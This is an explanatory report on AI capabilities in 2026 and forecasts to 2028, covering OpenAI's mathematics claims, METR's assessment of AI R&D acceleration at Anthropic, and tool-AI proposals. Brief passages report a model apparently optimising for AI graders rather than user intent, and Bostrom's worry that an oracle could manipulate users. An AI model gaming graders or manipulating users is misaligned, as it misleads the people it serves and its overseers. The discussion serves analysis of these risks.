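The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes proof, which addresses one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to show that a smooth fluid flow obeying the equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. According to company figures collected in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), some ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens to find the proof, and a second model took another 17 hours to formalize it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimates that the work would have cost a customer about $22 million.

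Human mathematicians were already close to a solution. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). Alpöge works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. If the allegation is true, the proof is weaker evidence that the system can come up with its own approach to a hard problem, though the system still had to complete the proof.

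Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. The Lean version is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it gives less support to the paper's written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) includes a small example of this. A user gave Astra the true theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a proof that wrongly factorized the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When the user asked for the argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof even though the error remained in the user's written version.

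They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The Lean theorem assumes more, so it doesn't establish what the paper claims. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

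On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claims full solutions to roughly 6% of those attempted.

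Even 6% would be an extraordinary rate if specialists had tried and failed to solve all the problems. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself. A model that poses its own questions can favour those it can answer. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how hard the whole set was.

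Independent checking has covered only part of the release. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated an argument the other two relied on, and it revised 14 more (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, considered only seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae still counted three withdrawals at the end of November, but that count is reassuring only if people have read the other manuscripts.

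One of the best-supported claims concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians knew that these real parts lie between 0 and 1 but couldn't rule out a strip of any fixed width at either edge of that range. The new paper rules out real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. It has a Lean proof, and a separate project has replicated the check. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. A mathematician can therefore confirm fairly easily that Lean checked the right claim.

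That is harder for the Yang–Mills result, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. The company said its model had proved the mathematical existence of the theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, which would solve half of another prize problem. OpenAI convened five outside physicists to check whether about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it did. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

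Peter Woit of Columbia University denies that the work solves half the problem. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he also attacks OpenAI for describing some related material as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. Lean can check what follows from a definition but not whether the definition captures what physicists meant.

### Software and computer use

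AI agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The port covered 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day. At one second per line, the engineer would have needed over 13 hours to read a day's output, so the project must have depended heavily on automatic checks. A port suits such checks unusually well because the new program should behave like the old one. If the two give different results for the same input, one of them probably has a mistake.

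Other software work has no finished program to copy. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the November models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software test, up from 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even good scores leave out some of what matters. A program can pass every test on the day it is finished and still be too confusing for the next engineer to change safely, which may take months to discover.

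Agents can also combine programming with other kinds of computer work. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access to the original Astra, used it to build a web version of the Library of Alexandria as it might have looked around 250 BC. Visitors can walk through it, read the scrolls and compare theories about how the library was destroyed. Huxiu, which describes the project, cautions that almost all such examples come from people with early access or ties to OpenAI. OpenAI also edits its demonstrations, and one clip shows almost three minutes of work in 15 seconds.

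Benchmarks are less selective, though the companies ran most of the tests below on their own models. OSWorld tests models on operating ordinary desktop programs, AutomationBench on automated workflows, and Humanity's Last Exam on very hard academic questions.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | No figure |
| OSWorld 2.1 | No figure | 89.3% |
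| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 74.2% |

The two OSWorld scores come from different versions of the test, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. A headline OSWorld score gives the share of tasks an agent finished only if the scoring excludes partial credit. If each task has ten checkpoints and an agent passes nine of them every time, its partial-credit score is 90%, but it has completed none of the tasks. An employer would usually want to know the share of tasks finished, because an expense claim with the wrong total is worth much less than nine-tenths of a correct one.

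AutomationBench shows how much remains difficult. Even Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which beat Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's own comparison, scored only 53.9%.

### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. The model has to get into one machine and use what it finds there to reach others, which takes many steps. The strongest models can complete some of these attacks without human help, though not on every attempt.

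Quick feedback helps explain how they get through so many steps. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model has an 80% chance of success on each try. With one try at each step, it would complete the attack about 1% of the time. With up to three independent tries at each, it would succeed about 85% of the time. On a simulated network, a model usually gets immediate feedback on whether a step has worked, so it can try again. On a real network, failed attempts may alert the defenders, so success in an undefended simulation is weaker evidence that a model would succeed against a well-defended company.

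Models also search programs for security flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 in an internal test of rediscovering known flaws. Such a test is easy to score because the testers already have the answers. But some of the flaws may have appeared in a model's training data, and finding a new flaw also requires judging whether suspicious code is really dangerous.

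### Laboratories, robots and a shop

A 2025 randomized trial tested whether AI models helped 153 novices with biology laboratory work and found no significant effect on its main endpoint. But the trial was small enough to miss a real benefit. If it had split the novices evenly and AI had raised their success rate from 10% to 20%, it would have detected the difference only about 40% of the time. The models have also improved a lot since then, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Still, the result is a reason not to infer practical help from high scores on written biology questions, because a novice with the right instructions may still contaminate a sample and not find out for days.

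Physical work without human hands is harder still. The best evidence of success comes from self-driving cars. The AGI Society points to Waymo's published safety research, which compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Driving is demanding, but it is only one task, and a car that drives well can't do other physical work, such as unloading luggage. Nobody seems to have documented a general-purpose robot passing even the coffee test.

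One obstacle for robots is how slowly they practice. A computer that runs 1,000 copies of a ten-second software test can make 360,000 attempts in an hour, while a robot that takes five minutes to make coffee can make 12. Somebody also has to refill the machine and wipe the counter. Developers can train robots in simulation, but a simulated kitchen may not accurately reproduce how a wet cup slips or a cupboard door sticks.

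An AI that ran a shop in San Francisco did badly, even though running a small business requires no special dexterity if people do the physical work. According to Huxiu, the AI fell behind on the rent and approved requests for leave without proper thought, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss alone proves little, since many new shops lose money. A fair test would compare it with a shop that had the same lease, stock and budget but a human manager. The late rent is stronger evidence of bad management, because paying on time requires only keeping track of when rent is due and setting money aside.

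A shop also gives its manager very little to learn from. Four months include only about four rent payments, and if sales fall in the third month, the cause might be a price change, a bad supplier or the weather. The manager can't run the month again with different prices.

### What checking explains

AI systems generally do best where a program can quickly check whether an answer is right. Such checks make reinforcement learning easier and let an agent find and correct its mistakes during a task.

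OpenAI's mathematics papers allow a fairly direct comparison between correctness and readability, because Lean can check an argument but not whether a reader can follow it. Most of the arguments have held up so far, but the writing has drawn many complaints. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and may have put little effort into the prose.

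The strongest systems also have difficulty with unclear goals, and progress has been uneven. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models were asked to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for over 13 minutes and built the site without asking anything, while the original Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Yet Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the November version solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He relies on his own impressions and those of other users, but Sam Altman also conceded that OpenAI needed to do more to make the new models pleasant to work with.

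Mowshowitz adds that the new Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Automatic scoring helps only if the score measures the right thing. A grader that gives higher scores to long, confident reports will train a model to write them, whether or not they are correct.

The pattern has clear exceptions. Robots still struggle to put a cup of coffee on a table. A camera can easily check the result, but each attempt is slow and expensive. At OpenAI, agents did much better at answering technical questions than at writing code to run finished models, though code is usually easier to test automatically than an explanation. Checking can also be expensive, since testing a change to a large system may require thousands of machines and realistic traffic.

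Conversation and translation are exceptions of the opposite kind. No program can reliably score either, yet language models were good at both before developers made heavy use of automatically scored tasks, because the models had an enormous amount of human conversation and translated text to imitate. Shopkeepers write down very few of the small decisions that keep a shop open, so a model learning to run a shop has few examples to imitate, as well as slow feedback.

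## What AI systems may be able to do by the end of 2028

Forecasts for 2028 differ largely because people disagree about how soon AI can take over AI research. A program can quickly check some of this work. For example, a researcher can change how a small model trains, run the training for an hour and see whether the model's prediction error has fallen. Other work, such as choosing what to study next, may take months to prove right or wrong. If AI can soon do both kinds, each generation of models will help build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, and AI could surpass top human experts at nearly everything in 2027 or 2028. Otherwise, AI agents will probably manage much longer tasks by the end of 2028 but still need people to direct and check them.

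### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main evidence for the fast forecast is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work but used Anthropic's models for free.

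METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

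The estimate depends on how one does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and a factor of only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, with a different argument. As Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose scores used to rise 10 points a year but rose 19 in the past year. If the whole increase reflects a faster trend, the next year should bring at least another 19. If 5 of the 19 points came from the jump, as Ord's figure would imply, the next year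 should bring about 14.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. But there are only three of them, and their training runs all finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is a short period for distinguishing a steeper trend from a one-time jump.

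METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. So far, AI has mostly assisted researchers. One of them told METR that people can now give Claude ten ideas at once and see which ones work. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's AI research from start to finish under human supervision. METR found no major contributions that AI had made on its own, but it saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

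In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

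Readers can't examine most of the reasons for METR's conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing what drives the acceleration would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His explanation is plausible, but the redactions mean that outsiders must take the 80% figure on trust. They can check more of the claim about the pace. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after using public data to compare Anthropic with other companies.

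### From a doubling to superintelligence

A doubling of the overall pace would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, meaning how much ability researchers' methods get out of each unit of computing. The growth rates of the two therefore add up:

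growth in capability = growth in software efficiency + growth in training compute.

Suppose training compute and software each used to contribute 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. If the total rises to 4 while training compute still contributes 1, software must contribute 3, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software instead contributed two-thirds of the original total, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's results.

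Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour, since √9 = 3. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times the rate therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means that a researcher would get ten days of work done in each day, which would help more than having ten colleagues, who would have to coordinate.

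Her figure is close to the employees' twelvefold estimate, but the match may be a coincidence. If the overall pace rose only 1.4 times, as Ord thinks, and software and training compute used to contribute equally, software would be improving 1.8 times as fast and labour would need to rise only about threefold. The square root is also an assumption. Tripling the rate of software progress would take about five times as much labour if labour accounted for 70% of research output instead of half, and nearly forty times as much if it accounted for 30%.

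A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. The company asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, the agents multiply labour by about 1.7. A team whose members were 12 times as productive with agents should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 people. The answers may be too low, because researchers would hesitate to give up colleagues whose knowledge they'd need later, and the survey covers a different company's tools. Even so, the two companies' figures are hard to reconcile.

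Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, is that AI could become superintelligent within a year if the acceleration compounds. Rodriguez describes one way this could happen. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. If stronger models then made the next two years' worth in six months, and the next in three, the remaining steps would take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

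In principle, any amount of progress could then happen within the next year. Real research would reach some limit, but perhaps only after AI had far surpassed people.

The result depends heavily on how much shorter each step is than the last. If each step took 80% as long as the one before instead of 50%, the series would add up to 48 months. Anthropic would then make about seven years' worth of progress at its earlier pace between October 2026 and the end of 2028. If the pace stayed at double the earlier one, it would make a little over four years' worth. Even that would be a lot, given how far language models came between 2022 and 2026.

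### A superhuman researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two stages:

- AI is a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
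- AI is "top-expert-dominating" when it is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so that it could automate all white-collar work.

The first kind of system could still be fairly narrow. It might be better than everyone at AI research but unable to run a hospital or edit a novel. The second kind would meet most definitions of general AI, including the one in OpenAI's charter.

All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will dominate top experts before 2028, so their chance for the end of 2028 must be at least as high. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

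Lifland and colleagues start from METR's two main estimates. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace by a factor of 1.7 if one multiplies the contributions, or 1.8 if one adds them. They use 1.7 and get the following dates.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
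| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which software improvements sustain themselves | 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

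Most of the dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, or Anthropic's employees have overestimated their productivity, several of the dates would move later.

The last method is also weak because it keeps only the runs that match the new figure, which are a small and unusual part of the group's model. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The forecasters looked for reasons why the model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. When they kept only the runs that also showed a factor of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

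In the median run that the group kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Models have failed at designing evaluations for METR and at open-ended research, which makes this doubtful. The companies' internal models may be better, but outsiders can't test them. The group's date depends more on research taste than on programming, because an automated researcher with poor judgement would waste a lot of computing power on bad experiments.

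Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, calls METR's assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

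### Spending, experiments and messy work

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer the rival explanation that progress is faster because companies are spending more. If they are right, progress should slow when spending can no longer grow so quickly. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. He points out that more revenue means more money for computing.

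METR's finding about training compute counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but companies also spend money on experiments, staff and running agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. For the top tenth of researchers, the figure was at least $23,000 a day. If the median grew at the same monthly rate for another year, it would reach nearly $800,000 a day. That growth will have to slow, even if OpenAI's own costs are far below what customers pay.

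The two explanations overlap, because a company that runs more agents uses more AI and spends more money. METR could be right that AI causes most of the acceleration, and Imas and Garicano could also be right that money sustains it. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how fast Anthropic would improve if its spending on agents and experiments stopped growing, which METR's public evidence does not show.

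Waiting for experiments could also limit the pace. Suppose researchers spend five days of a ten-day round of research thinking and programming, and the other five waiting for a training run. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the round would take 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 days, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking and programming would only double the pace. Researchers can run more experiments at once or choose smaller ones, but this takes more computing power or better judgement. In Cotra's formula, by contrast, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments.

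METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power and found no significant ones that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The 12-month outlook starts in October 2026, so it doesn't cover the last 14 months before the end of 2028, when earlier progress would have used up more of the easy ideas.

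*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown for another reason. Companies once used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share very quickly by taking computing power from other kinds of training. A company that raises the share from 1% to 10% gets ten times as much reinforcement learning without buying more computers, but once the share reaches 50%, it can only double again. The post predicts that time horizon growth will return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but still gives a median estimate of about three years until AGI.

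Even if AI systems' test scores keep rising quickly, their ability to do useful work may lag behind. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were useless for most tasks. Naam has argued from company data that success on real research tasks is falling further behind the benchmark forecasts.

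Expert panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute published its latest medians in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) in 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

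The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that dominates top experts would have to do even better, so the difference in definitions explains little of the gap between the two groups. Timing may explain more, because the panel answered in April and May, before the release of Astra, the Navier–Stokes announcement and METR's assessment.

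### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizons allow a simpler extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours in March 2026. If horizons keep doubling every *d* months, the horizon after *m* months will be

16 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours.

METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months, and more recent estimates are about four months. The 21 months from March 2026 to December 2027 allow three doublings at the older rate and 5.25 at the more recent one.

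| Doubling time | Horizon in December 2027 | Horizon in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 609 hours, or 15 working weeks | About 4,870 hours, or over two working years |
| Seven months | 128 hours, or 3 working weeks | About 420 hours, or 10 to 11 working weeks |

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours instead of 16, every projected date would slip by four or seven months, depending on the doubling time. But by the end of 2028, the projections from those two doubling times differ by a factor of nearly 12.

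Recent measurements support the faster rate. The model o1 had a time horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. Fifteen months later, METR measured a horizon of 16 hours. Doubling every seven months would have produced about 3 hours by then, and doubling every four months about 9. However, the 16-hour measurement was at the limit of what the test could handle, and the fast doublings may not last.

With a horizon of 609 hours, AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 15 weeks, if the tasks were as clearly defined as METR's. A company that could check the results easily might benefit greatly by running several attempts and keeping one that worked. Even with the 128-hour horizon, a programmer could hand over projects that now take most of a month.

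An AI with either time horizon would still fail half of its attempts at tasks of that length, so neither figure would mean that it could replace someone in a job for that long. Todd reports that the best 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. At the same ratio, the 80% horizons in December 2027 would be about 114 hours at the faster rate and 24 hours at the slower one. A job also includes tasks that nobody has defined, which METR's original task set largely leaves out.

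Researchers might not be able to measure such a horizon directly. At $150 an hour, METR's usual four human attempts at a single 609-hour task would cost about $365,000 and take months. METR would have to rely much more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

The OpenAI data suggest a slower timetable for real research. Fitting METR's curve to the company's success rates gave a 50% horizon of about 2¼ hours in October 2026, doubling about every five months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about 16 hours in December 2027 and 83 hours, or two working weeks, in December 2028. Agents would then match, on OpenAI's own work, the level Mythos had reached on METR's test 21 months earlier. This projection is based on only two dates, and according to the earlier estimates, the 80% horizon hardly grew between them.

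### How earlier forecasts did

Most recent forecasts predicted slower AI progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened over about 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
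| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
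| When AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading their predictions for the next six months as predictions for the next six to 18 months.

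The largest errors concern mathematics and programming, where automatic checks have helped models improve. Forecasts about the use of AI at work were much closer, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This record is a good reason to expect the panels' dates to be too late for tasks that programs can check, but a weaker reason to think their dates for AI that outperforms professionals in every office occupation are wrong by decades.

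*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to about 75% as new data came in. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. But OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

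Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published them in a spreadsheet that others can check. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They calculate that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% of the pace gives a range from about August 2027 to late 2028. These dates are later than the ones they now give, but still fall mostly within the next two years.

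The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Nine months later, both thought AI would probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but these moved by several years mainly because of one heavily redacted report, so they could move back.

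### What to look for in 2027

Scores for new models should help show whether Anthropic had a one-off jump or is on a faster trend. On the scale of the earlier example, a rise of about 14 points by October 2027 would support Ord, while a rise of 19 would support METR. A much larger rise would suggest that the acceleration is compounding, as Cotra's extrapolation requires. Outsiders may see these scores late, since developers could keep their best models internal for months.

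AI's contributions to research would be more informative than its scores. The fast forecast would look much stronger if an AI system chose a research question, ran the experiments and found an improvement that its developer used in the next flagship model, with people only checking the result. If the important ideas still come from people at the end of 2027, most of the dates in the AI Futures Project's table will have been wrong. If there is no superhuman researcher by February 2027, that alone would be weak evidence against the forecast, because February 2027 is the median date and half of the runs put the arrival later.

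At OpenAI, agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks would have to rise far above October's 35% while researchers kept delegating the same kinds of tasks. If the 50% horizon kept growing but the 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes, agents would remain useful assistants that people had to watch closely. METR could also repeat its test of designing evaluations, mixing in human proposals without telling the judges which were which. A good result for AI would weaken the claim that models lack research judgement.

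Slower growth in revenue and computing budgets would help test Imas and Garicano's explanation. If capabilities still improved at twice the old pace, rising spending would explain less of the acceleration. If progress slowed too, their explanation would be more plausible, especially if AI systems were doing more of the research than before.

A deliberate slowdown would make all of this harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and several other companies supported him. If they do slow down, there might be no superhuman researcher in 2027 even though the companies could have built one. To tell whether they could have, outsiders would need to know which training runs the companies had postponed and what they had expected those runs to produce.

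## Proposals to keep AI narrow during the transition

Some researchers would rather change what AI companies build than slow them down. They want people to get most of the benefits of advanced AI without any system that is at once broad, highly skilled and autonomous. Some want these limits only for the transition, when AI goes from assisting human work to exceeding people at most of it. These proposals are often called "narrow" or "tool" AI, but most of them restrict a system's autonomy rather than its breadth.

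### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four kinds of advanced AI:

- An oracle only answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign pursues long-range goals in the world without waiting for commands.
- A tool is software that doesn't act as an agent at all.

These kinds differ in autonomy, and any of them could be narrow or broad. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* points out that a calculator is already a narrow superhuman oracle. Bostrom thought that anyone who could build an oracle for every kind of question could probably build the other kinds of general AI too. If so, keeping such a system an oracle depends on its owner's choice.

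Oracles are fairly easy to cut off from the outside world, and some of their answers are much easier for people to check than to find. But the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists several of Bostrom's worries. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or influence the world to make it more predictable. An owner could also misuse an oracle that worked perfectly.

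The best-known case for tools comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky thought general AI could work in the same way. On his account, tools and agents start with the same calculation:

*A* = the action that maximizes *P*, given the data *D*,

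where *P* might be the speed of a journey. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool displays it with an explanation and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the second one.

Bostrom doubted that the calculation is harmless once the search behind it is powerful enough. In one of his examples, a program searching for a circuit that would produce a regular signal arrived at a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. That circuit was harmless, but an engineer might not spot the strange part of a plan with ten thousand steps. Bostrom also suggested that an explicit agent might be more predictable than a tool, because its designers could state its goals separately from its beliefs. This argument is less persuasive for language models, because nobody writes their goals into a separate component that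 an engineer could read.

### General ability from many services

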